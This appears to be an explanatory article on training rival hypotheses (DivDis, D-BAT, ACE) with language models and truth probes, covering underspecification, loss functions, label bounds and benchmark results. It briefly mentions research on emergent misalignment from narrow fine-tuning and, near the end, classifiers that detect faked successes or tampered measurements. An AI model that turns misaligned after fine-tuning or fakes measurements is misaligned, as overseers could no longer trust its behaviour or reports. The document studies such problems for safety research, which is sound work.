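# Training Rival Hypotheses in Language Models and Truth Probes

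## How one training set can fit several rules

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples, but often several rules fit the same examples. Researchers call this underspecification. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly by using either the animal or the background. The two rules give different answers only on a new kind of picture, such as a cow in a desert. One remedy is to train several predictors that all fit the examples but disagree on new inputs, and then use a little extra information to pick the right one. Most of the evidence for this remedy comes from image classifiers. It is less clear how well it works on large language models, which do most of their learning before they see any labelled examples.

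### Heads, adapters and probes

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Text passes through the network in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activations (thousands of them in a large model). These encode what the network has extracted from the text so far, such as grammar, topic and tone. Training determines the network's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next.

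A hypothesis is a rule that fits the training labels and makes definite predictions on new inputs. Researchers can attach rival hypotheses to a language model in three places.

A head is a small output layer on top of the network. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) describes the usual recipe for BERT, an early language model from Google, in which a single added layer uses the activations for one special token to assign the text to a class. Training adjusts the head and the network together, and most of the computation goes into the network. A variant that takes less computation freezes the network and trains only what is added on top. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared the two approaches on a range of language tasks and found that the better choice depends on how closely the task resembles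 the pretraining. Several heads can share one network and so give several predictions for the same input.

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. LoRA, the common low-rank kind, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-1 adapter adds only 8,192. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task leads to misaligned behaviour on many unrelated prompts.

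A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the model's activations without changing the model. It computes a score w · a + b, where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant, and it classifies a statement as true when the score is above zero. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a direction for correct answers that is found by averaging over fifty labelled examples and takes one multiplication of lists to apply. Such a direction may not represent what its name suggests. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and that early layers seem to capture surface features of the statements instead.

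### True, or widely believed

Suppose someone trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones. The labelled examples are familiar facts, which nearly everybody believes, and plain falsehoods, which hardly anybody believes. The hypotheses "is true" and "is widely believed" then both fit every label. They give different answers only for falsehoods that most people believe and truths that most people would deny.

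| Statement | Where it occurs | Answer under "is true" | Answer under "is widely believed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Source data, label "true" | Yes | Yes |
| Spiders have four legs. | Source data, label "false" | No | No |
| Humans use only a tenth of their brains. | New input, no label | No | Yes |
| In botany, a banana is a berry. | New input, no label | Yes | No |

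Adding any number of statements like the first two would not help, because both rules would still score 100%. The intended feature and the misleading one always coincide in the source data, which is called a complete correlation. The last two rows belong to the target data, the inputs on which the hypotheses may disagree. Target data usually comes without labels.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the standard definition. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In symbols, the candidates form the set

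F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε },

where F contains every predictor that the procedure could produce, L(f) is the average loss of f on the source distribution and ε is a small tolerance. Ordinary training returns one member of this set, and the source data give no reason to prefer it to the others. D'Amour and colleagues tested this on image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. Held-out scores stayed level while behaviour on purpose-built stress tests varied from one run to the next.

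The example of popular belief is realistic for language models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that researchers have found in models' activations as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, which could well give the wrong answer when an error is popular. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), researchers deliberately planted much cruder misleading cues in training data. A model might learn from them, for example, that answers containing a year are more likely to be correct.

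### Diversify, then disambiguate

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), the source of the cows and camels example, presents a two-step remedy called DivDis. The diversify step trains several predictors to fit the source data but differ on the target data. The predictors are heads on one shared network, and an extra term in the training objective pushes their predictions on target inputs apart. This step needs no target labels. With the statements in the table, one head might learn to accept the claim about brains and the other to reject it.

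The disambiguate step chooses among the predictors. In this example, one label would be enough, because anyone who looks up the claim about brains can tell which head is right. Lee and colleagues prefer to label the inputs on which the heads differ most. Labeling a random sample also works but wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree. In their third option, a person inspects which part of the input each head depends on, without using any target labels.

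*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the diversify step misses the intended hypothesis, labelling cannot recover it. The step can easily miss it, because many other hypotheses may fit the source data. The two target statements in the table allow four combinations of answers. "Is true" gives one and "is widely believed" gives another. The other two accept both statements or reject both, and a flexible enough network could produce either while fitting the source data perfectly. Twenty target statements allow over a million combinations, nearly all of them meaningless.

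Benoit and colleagues proved that disagreement among hypotheses does not guarantee that any of them beats chance. For n target inputs with yes-or-no labels, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the inputs, but none is right more than half the time. The network or its training must therefore also favour sensible rules. In their experiments, using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

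### Why different random seeds may repeat one rule

A simpler way to get several predictors is to train an ordinary ensemble, which consists of the same network trained several times from different random seeds. However, every run may learn the same rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label. The networks relied only on the digit, which is the simpler feature, and ensembles of independently trained networks did not fix this. Ensembles did help when the competing features were equally simple.

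Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on the same kind of images. Swapping the digits raised its error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. The network began to use the photographs only in later rounds of training, after Yunis blocked the weight directions that had mattered most in earlier rounds.

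Lee and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy on their version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. Every waterbird in the source data appears against water and every landbird against land. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a predictor's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, typically birds shown against the opposite background. An ordinary ensemble of two predictors reached 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better predictor raised that only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis, also with two predictors, reached 82.4%.

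Seeds can still matter. D'Amour and colleagues found runs that differed only in their seed but had learned different shortcuts. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, observed that two such runs disagree on unlabelled test points about as often as either one makes a mistake. But that much disagreement may come from scattered mistakes on hard inputs rather than from the runs having learned different rules. An ensemble can produce a second rule by luck, but it has no mechanism for doing so when one rule is much easier to learn than the rest.

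### What changes with a large pretrained model

A network that starts from random weights has to learn its features, the patterns that its activations register, from the task's own data. A pretrained model already has features, and all the heads and probes on it use the same ones. This may help, because those features may already include the harder concept, but it can also limit the method. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced another way of training for disagreement, criticizes an earlier procedure with two heads on a fixed network because the heads cannot recover the harder feature if training on the source task has already removed it. I think general pretraining is less likely to remove that feature than training on the source task alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature will be there.

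*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined a method that retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that the rest of the network has learned the right features well enough. The method could raise worst-group accuracy but was still vulnerable to misleading cues.

Pretraining also makes a model favour some rules over others. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation, and instructions could not always overcome a strong preference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for alternative outcomes,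 but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning could predict how aligned the model would be after it, which suggests that the starting model determined much of the outcome.

Training many full copies of a model with billions of weights is expensive, so researchers have reason to add small heads, adapters or probes to one shared copy instead. The results may be less varied, however. Radiya-Dixit (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, found that the weights of fine-tuned BERT models stay close to those of the pretrained model. Features can also remain similar. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one true-or-false direction on the model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged inside 15 models to test the effect of fine-tuning. In every model, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false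 one at least 94% of the time.

Disagreement is harder to detect in free text than between classifier heads that answer "yes" or "no", because two paragraphs can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Asking one model repeatedly also does not reliably bring out the rival readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that on between 50.3% and 73.0% of underspecified tasks from MBPP, a set of programming exercises, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved indistinguishably. Training for variety has not solved this so far. Yunis tried several diversity objectives on language models, and none did better than an ensemble with different random seeds.

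Finally, the unlabelled target inputs must include cases where the rules disagree. If a pool of statements includes no popular errors, "is true" and "is widely believed" give identical answers, and no training objective can distinguish them. Benoit and colleagues varied the share of target images on which the rival rules agree, which is one minus what other researchers call the mix rate. Accuracy fell to chance as that share approached 100%, and it dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the share differed from the one that suited each method. Yunis objects that the right target inputs may not be known in advance. This is a serious objection for a language model, since somebody has to guess where two rules will disagree before seeing either fail.

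### Four questions to put to every case

- Did training produce rival predictors? They have to fit the source data about equally well and give different answers on target inputs. Different weights, or different wording, are not enough.
- Do the predictors correspond to concepts that a person would recognise? "Is widely believed" is such a concept. A rule that accepts an arbitrary half of the target statements is not, even if it disagrees with its rivals as much as anyone could wish.
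- Is the intended predictor among them? An experimenter who holds the target labels can check this directly. Without labels, a set of varied and intelligible predictors may still lack the one that matters.
- What did it cost to pick it? The bill includes target labels, human inspection and the work of finding inputs on which the predictors differ. Where people share the popular error themselves, their labels will favour the wrong predictor.

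## The DivDis experiment with two heads on a text classifier

Lee and colleagues presented DivDis at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Most of their experiments use images, but one uses text, which makes it the natural starting point for language models.

### The training objective

At every training step, the shared network and its N heads process one batch of source examples and one batch of target inputs, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce

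Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i),

where f_i is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants that set how much the second and third terms count.

L_xent is the cross-entropy on the source data, the usual loss for a classifier. It is low when a head gives high probability to the correct labels, so minimizing it keeps every head consistent with the source examples. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target inputs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. L_reg compares how often a head predicts each label on the target inputs with proportions the researcher chose in advance, often those of the source data.

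The last term, L_reg, is optional, but it penalizes a useless solution in which a head answers "yes" to every target input. Such a head has zero mutual information with any other head because its output never varies. The class proportions L_reg uses need not be accurate. On Waterbirds, setting the share of one class to 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

The objective has another loophole. Lee and colleagues compute the mutual information from the heads' probabilities rather than their final answers, so two heads that give "yes" a probability of one half on every target input also score zero. L_reg does not penalise them if the chosen proportions are equal. Lee and colleagues' heads evidently did not do this, since their predictions were accurate.

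In a toy problem with points on a plane, both heads spent about the first 100 steps learning nearly the same boundary, the one that ordinary training finds. Then the mutual information fell and their boundaries diverged, while both heads continued to fit the source data. Each step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary training step because the network also processes the target batch.

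### Why independence rather than disagreement

Lee and colleagues object to the simpler method of training the heads to give different answers, because a head and its exact opposite disagree about everything while using the same feature. Suppose one head accepts statements that are widely believed. A second head could do the same on the familiar source statements and the reverse on the target statements. It would fit every source label and contradict the first head on every target input, but it would still depend only on popularity.

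Mutual information treats such a reversal as a copy. Take two heads that answer yes or no, and suppose that each answers yes to half of the target inputs. Their mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b)) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of answers. Here p(a, b) is the share of inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. The product p₁(a) p₂(b) is the share one would expect if the heads were unrelated, which in this case is always 1/4.

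If the heads always agree, "yes, yes" and "no, no" each have a share of 1/2. Each contributes ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ ln 2, so the total is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the heads always disagree, "yes, no" and "no, yes" each have a share of 1/2, and the total is again ln 2. If the heads are independent, all four combinations have a share of 1/4. Every logarithm is then ln 1 = 0, so the total is 0.

| Share of target inputs on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
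|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
| 95% | 0.495 |
| 75% | 0.131 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.131 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

DivDis thus penalises a second head equally for being an exact copy of the first or an exact reversal of it, and favours heads that agree on half of the inputs. But a head that sorted the target statements by length could be just as independent of the first.

### Negation words in MultiNLI

The text experiment uses MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Contradictions in this dataset contain the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often, so a classifier can do well by detecting these words. This shortcut fails on "The museum was empty" and "Nobody was in the museum", which is an entailment with a negation word. It also fails on "The museum was empty" and "The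 museum was crowded", which is a contradiction without one.

Lee and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word appears. They removed the minority groups from the source data, so that negation words and contradiction always coincided there, but left the target data intact. Some groups are tiny. Of the 206,175 pairs in the full dataset, only 1,521 are entailments with a negation word.

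A negation word is either present or absent, so this cue alone cannot separate three labels. The misleading rule predicts contradiction when a negation word appears, and otherwise has to use something else, such as what the sentences mean, to distinguish entailment from neutral.

Lee and colleagues used 16 target labels to choose between the network's two heads. They compared DivDis with two methods for improving performance on small groups. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a model once and then again with more weight on the examples the first run got wrong. Group DRO, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

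| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 53.2% | 22.8% |
| Group DRO | 79.1% | 39.8% |
| JTT | 80.0% | 40.5% |
| DivDis without L_reg | 80.3% | 67.6% |
| DivDis | 79.9% | 71.5% |

DivDis beat JTT by 31 points on the worst group, but their averages were almost the same because small groups have little effect on an average. The contribution of L_reg is less certain, because the two versions of DivDis differ by about as much as repeated runs of one version.

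JTT is a better baseline here than ordinary training. Both JTT and Group DRO need minority examples in the source data to give weight to, and Lee and colleagues had removed them all, so it is odd that ordinary training averaged 27 points less than JTT. Something other than the negation cue may have lowered its score, and the gap between 22.8% and 71.5% probably overstates what the disagreeing heads achieved.

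DivDis also had the unlabelled target inputs and the 16 labels, which the other methods lacked. Lee and colleagues partly controlled for this in an experiment on chest X-rays. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. They also tested pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data. For patients without a drain, the chance that a diseased image scored above a healthy one was 0.717 with ordinary training, 0.721 with pseudo-labelling and 0.737 with DivDis. Unlabelled data alone therefore explained little of the gain, though the gain was small. The MultiNLI comparison had no such control.

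It is also unclear what the rejected head learned from MultiNLI, because Lee and colleagues report only the chosen head's accuracy. For the images that join a digit to a photograph, they mapped the regions that influenced each head and found that one head used the digit and the other the photograph. They report no similar analysis for text. The chosen head's 71.5% accuracy shows that it resisted the shortcut fairly well, but doesn't show whether the other head adopted it.

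DivDis's advantage over older methods mostly depends on the correlation being complete. The standard version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, includes some counterexamples in the source data. On that version, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% after tuning with group labels, compared with 55.0% for DivDis. When both methods were tuned on average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis also scored lower than Group DRO on one of four completely correlated versions of CelebA, with 67.1% compared with 83.7%.

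### Which language model, and did its weights change?

Lee and colleagues do not name the network they used for MultiNLI, but it was probably BERT. They write in the notes to their released code that experiments of this type build on the Group DRO code, which includes scripts for MultiNLI. A later paper on the same negation cue, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), used the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million weights. Researchers now work with language models hundreds of times larger.

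The published algorithm updates all parameters at every step, with no distinction between the shared network and the heads. This suggests that training changed the whole language model, although the paper does not say so explicitly for MultiNLI. If so, training the heads to be independent could have changed the features themselves, and the second head was not limited to the features learned in pretraining. The result would then be weak evidence about heads on a frozen model.

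The weight λ₁ on mutual information was 1,000 for MultiNLI and 10 for the completely correlated image datasets. Someone using the method on new text would have to choose this weight with few target labels. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide to the right settings, but they checked this on Waterbirds and CelebA, not on text.

### Choosing a head with few labels

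DivDis ranks every target input x by the total difference between the heads' predictions, Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|. A person labels the m inputs with the largest differences, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues call this active querying. In random querying, the person labels a random sample instead, which has the advantage that the labelling can be done before the heads are trained. On the images of digits and photographs, one label was enough for active querying, while random querying worked with 32.

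Lee and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of random labels. Let Δ be the gap between the error rates of the best head and the second best on the target data, and let δ be the acceptable risk of choosing the wrong head. Then

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough, where log is the natural logarithm. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average over a random sample can stray from the true value. For one head, the chance that its measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). If no head is off by more than that, the best head still has the lowest measured error. The chance that at least one of the N heads is off is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

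Suppose there are two heads, the acceptable risk is 5% and the error rates differ by 30 percentage points. Then log 2N is 1.386 and −log δ is 2.996. They add up to 4.382, so m = 8.764 / 0.09 = 97.4, or 98 labels. With 20 heads instead of two, the bound rises only to 149. With two heads whose error rates differ by 10 points, it rises to 877.

Lee and colleagues call m the required number of labels, but their proof shows only that m is sufficient. Far fewer are often enough. Suppose two heads give different answers on 30% of the target inputs and the better head is right on all of those. A label for any one of these inputs then identifies the better head. Nine randomly chosen inputs include at least one of them with a probability of about 96%, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. Active querying needs only one label because it chooses an input on which the heads disagree.

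If the better head is right on only 80% of the disagreements, one label picks the wrong head a fifth of the time, and bringing that risk below 5% takes seven labels drawn at random from the disagreements. In MultiNLI, both heads can also be wrong about the same input in different ways, and labelling that input does not help choose between them. Sixteen labels therefore seem reasonable for the text experiment, but the bound does not apply to them because it assumes a random sample, while active querying selects the most extreme disagreements. A head could be right about those and still be worse on the target data as a whole.

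### How much depends on the unlabelled data

The main criticism of DivDis came from Benoit and colleagues, who compared it with D-BAT, the method introduced in *Agree to Disagree*. D-BAT trains separate models one after another instead of several heads at once. The first model learns in the ordinary way. The second starts from random weights, and training makes it fit the source data while adding a penalty on every unlabelled input:

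−ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers. If the first model is certain of "yes", the penalty is 0.11 when the second gives "yes" a probability of 10%, and 2.30 when it gives 90%. D-BAT therefore favors complete disagreement, which Lee and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

Benoit and colleagues showed that either choice can be right, depending on the unlabelled data. They used points in a square, where the true rule separates left from right and the misleading rule separates top from bottom. The source data come only from the two quarters where these rules agree. To compare the two losses fairly, they built a version of DivDis that also trains one classifier at a time, starting with the misleading rule.

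When the rules disagreed on every unlabelled point, D-BAT found the true rule. Sequential DivDis found a diagonal boundary halfway between the two rules, because independence required it to agree with the misleading rule on half of the points. When the rules agreed on half of the unlabelled points, sequential DivDis found the true rule, and D-BAT found the exact reverse of the misleading rule, even though this contradicted the source labels. The original DivDis, which trains both heads together, also succeeded when the rules agreed on half of the points and failed when they disagreed on all of them.

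The same pattern appeared with images of digits and with photographs, and changing the weight of the diversity term did not make up for an unsuitable set of unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues advise estimating how often the rules agree and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data in which the rules agree on a suitable share of examples.

Neither is easy for a concept like truth. If "is true" and "is widely believed" agree on 95% of an ordinary collection of statements, two heads that learned exactly these rules would have a mutual information of 0.495 (see the table above), not far below the 0.693 of two identical heads. Training could reduce the loss by replacing one of the rules with a more arbitrary one. To prevent this, somebody would have to find enough false statements that are widely believed, and true ones that aren't, to raise the mix rate from 5% to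 about 50%.

The MultiNLI experiment suggests that DivDis can tolerate some mismatch between its loss and the rules it is meant to separate. If three labels are equally common, two independent heads agree on a third of the inputs. The true rule and a rule that uses negation words only to spot contradictions probably agree more often, since they can give the same label to every entailment or neutral pair that has no negation word. The loss did not favour exactly this pair of rules, but one head still did well on the worst group.

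### How much depends on the pretrained network

Benoit and colleagues also varied the network and its pretraining. They tested on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of object. The second-best network was between 10 and 20 percentage points less accurate than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. With the second-best network for Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported 82.4%. Using five heads instead of two gave 48.4%.

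Networks that were better in general did not reliably do better with these two methods. The network with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did badly with both, and the network ranked third failed completely with DivDis on both datasets. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the best hypothesis was always chosen, so these failures arose in training the hypotheses rather than in choosing among them.

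The best network for D-BAT also depends on the unlabelled data, so a network's result on one task is a poor guide to how well it will do on another. In a further experiment, Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train two kinds of network on the same source data and changed only the unlabelled images. With one set of images, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet18, a standard image network, reached 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With the other set, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet18 rose to 77.0%.

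All these experiments used images, although Benoit and colleagues expect most of their conclusions to hold for other data. If they are right, the problem may be worse for large language models, because a researcher who wants to know what one particular model has learned cannot replace it with another that suits the method. Benoit and colleagues suggest building each hypothesis on a different architecture or a different pretraining run, but this would give up the shared network that lets researchers add heads with little extra compute.

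More recently, *UNMASK* (2026) tested which cues BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, use to classify MultiNLI pairs, by removing a cue and measuring how the predictions change. Negation words in the second sentence were still among the cues for contradiction, but the largest effects came from words that the two sentences share. Having more than two words in common was a cue for entailment, and removing this cue lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15 percentage points on average. Long or short second sentences were a cue for "neutral".

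This complicates the idea that MultiNLI contains two rival rules. A head could use negation words to spot contradictions and shared words to tell many entailments from neutral pairs, while making little use of what the sentences mean. Two heads could also disagree about negation while both rely on shared words.

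## The ACE experiments on text and on tampered measurements

DivDis and D-BAT each favour a particular amount of disagreement, and both do badly when the unlabelled data do not match it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, which trains two heads to disagree confidently on a share of the target inputs set by the researcher and leaves them free to agree on the rest. The tests include a text classification task and a harder problem in which a classifier built on a language model must distinguish real successes from faked ones.

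### How the loss works

The mix rate r is the share of target inputs on which two concepts give different answers:

r = P( C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x) ).

Suppose the concepts are "is true" and "is widely believed", and the target data consist of 1,000 statements. If 50 are popular errors and 50 are truths that most people deny, the mix rate is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The popular errors have the pattern (no, yes) because they are false but widely believed, and the unpopular truths have the pattern (yes, no).

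The researcher does not know which statements these are and only has to guess a minimum for how many there are. A guess of 0.1, split equally between the patterns, means 50 statements for each.

Head 1 gives each statement a probability p₁ of "yes", and head 2 gives it a probability p₂. ACE turns these into two scores:

score for (no, yes) = (1 − p₁) p₂

score for (yes, no) = p₁ (1 − p₂)

It ranks all 1,000 statements by the score for (no, yes) and keeps the top 50, then does the same for (yes, no). For each statement it keeps, it adds a penalty of −ln(score) to the usual loss on the source data. In the table, the 50th-highest score in each ranking is assumed to be 0.5.

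| Statement | p₁ | p₂ | Score for (no, yes) | Score for (yes, no) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.06 | Penalty of 0.58, pushing the heads towards (no, yes) |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.54 | Penalty of 0.62, pushing the heads towards (yes, no) |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | None |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |

Both heads assign a fairly high probability to C being true, and ACE does not penalise this agreement. D-BAT would add a penalty of 1.71 for C because it penalises agreement on every target input.

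ACE is a form of self-training because it uses the heads' predictions to choose the statements they are trained to disagree about. This can go wrong early on if the heads start out nearly identical. When p₁ and p₂ are both close to p, each score is close to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. ACE then selects the statements for which both heads' predictions are least certain, which may be obscure rather than contested. Daniels and colleagues start with an assumed rate of zero and raise it a little after each pass through the data. This helped most when the assumed rate was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low.

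Training also works on small batches. For both images and text, each batch has 64 target inputs, so 5% per pattern comes to three inputs after rounding down. If exactly 5% of the target data have a given pattern, about 37% of batches will contain fewer than three such inputs by chance, and ACE will have to fill the remaining places with inputs that lack the pattern. Assuming a rate somewhat below the true one makes these shortfalls less likely.

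### Why a lower bound is enough

The theoretical case for ACE uses the idea of a proper scoring rule. Here, a loss is proper if no pair of heads can have a lower loss than the correct pair of concepts.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 statements, of which half are true and half are widely believed. Two heads that have learned exactly these concepts agree on 90% of the statements. Their mutual information is 0.368, so DivDis would penalize them more than a pair that agrees on only half. D-BAT would penalize them even more, because its penalty grows without limit as both heads become certain of the same answer on the 900 statements where they agree. ACE selects the 50 false statements that are widely believed and the 50 true ones that are not. Its penalty is zero because the heads already disagree about these with full confidence.

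Daniels and colleagues proved the general versions of these claims for two concepts. D-BAT is proper only when the mix rate is 1. DivDis is proper only when the concepts are statistically independent on the target data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if the answer for each concept is "yes" on half the examples. ACE is proper whenever the assumed rate for each pattern does not exceed the true rate. Benoit and colleagues had earlier found the same two favourable settings for DivDis and D-BAT in their experiments.

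If the researcher had assumed a rate of 0.5 for these statements, ACE would have to select at least 400 on which the correct concepts agree, and would train the heads to disagree on them. Assuming too low a rate is less harmful but also constrains the heads less. If the true mix rate is 0.5 and the researcher assumes 0.1, two heads can reduce the penalty to zero and still give the same answers on most of the contested statements.

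Daniels and colleagues also acknowledge that being proper is a weak condition. Ordinary training satisfies it too, because both concepts fit the source labels and there is no disagreement term. With ACE, two heads could reach zero by disagreeing confidently on any 100 statements, so ACE, like DivDis, still needs a network that tends to learn sensible rules.

### Tests on six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six completely correlated datasets. Five of these, including Waterbirds and CelebA, contain images or points on a plane, and the sixth is MultiNLI. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and tried ACE with assumed mix rates of 0.1 and 0.5.

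ACE did best when its assumed mix rate was below the true rate but fairly close to it. It lost its advantage when the assumed rate was too high or much too low. DivDis and D-BAT were also sensitive to the mix rate, broadly as the proofs predict.

Daniels and colleagues measured how well the heads learned both the intended and the misleading concept, whereas Lee and colleagues reported results only for the chosen head on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis learned the intended concept better than the misleading one, even though both fit the source data and ordinary training tends to result in models learning the misleading one.

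ACE can do poorly even when its assumption is valid. In one experiment, the unmodified version of Waterbirds supplied source data with some counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land:

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
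| ACE, assumed rate 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assumed rate 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With an assumed rate of 0.1, ACE was barely better than ordinary training on the worst group and well behind DivDis. With 0.5, it led DivDis by 3.2 points, but DivDis's results had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. ACE's gain was clearer in accuracy on backgrounds, where one of its heads had learned a concept that DivDis learned only roughly.

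ACE's success therefore depends on choosing a good assumed rate without target labels. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE with many different rates and comparing the total loss on held-out data, which includes the penalty on unlabelled target inputs. This loss should stay low until the assumed rate exceeds the true one. It gave a very strong signal on the artificial image datasets and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, they used the true mix rate and the test results to decide how large a rise in the loss should count as a sign that the assumed rate was too high, and they did not evaluate the procedure on text.

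The total loss was also useful for deciding when to stop training, because it tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues had recommended tuning DivDis by its accuracy on held-out source data. Daniels and colleagues found that the held-out source loss was uninformative about DivDis's test performance and misleading about ACE's, as one would expect from a complete correlation.

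### The MultiNLI results

For MultiNLI, Daniels and colleagues merged "entailment" and "neutral" into a single label, so the classifier only has to detect whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Negation words alone can then predict every source label, which was not possible in Lee and colleagues' three-label version.

Both heads shared one BERT model. The results appear only in graphs, without exact percentages. Across mix rates, ACE with an assumed rate of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, as it did on Waterbirds and CelebA. ACE's accuracy on MultiNLI cannot be compared with the 71.5% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis, because the two experiments used different numbers of labels, and guessing gives 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

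One pattern of disagreement is much more common than the other in this dataset. At a mix rate of 0.5, contradictions without a negation word make up 47% of the target data, while pairs that have a negation word but are not contradictions make up 3%. Even an assumed rate of 0.1, split equally between the two patterns, would require 5% of the second kind, more than the data contains. Daniels and colleagues instead set a single combined rate for both patterns on MultiNLI, Waterbirds and CelebA. This worked better than separate rates on these unbalanced datasets and worse on the balanced ones, and the choice made a large difference. Someone using ACE on new text would therefore need to know something about the balance of the patterns as well as their total number.

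MultiNLI is also a mild test of the claim that DivDis needs a mix rate near 0.5. Changing the mix rate changed how common contradictions were, and this moved the point at which the two concepts are independent:

| True mix rate | Mix rate at which DivDis is proper, MultiNLI | Mix rate at which DivDis is proper, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
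| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On MultiNLI, DivDis was never more than 0.12 away from its ideal point. On CelebA, the gap reached 0.30.

### Measurement tampering

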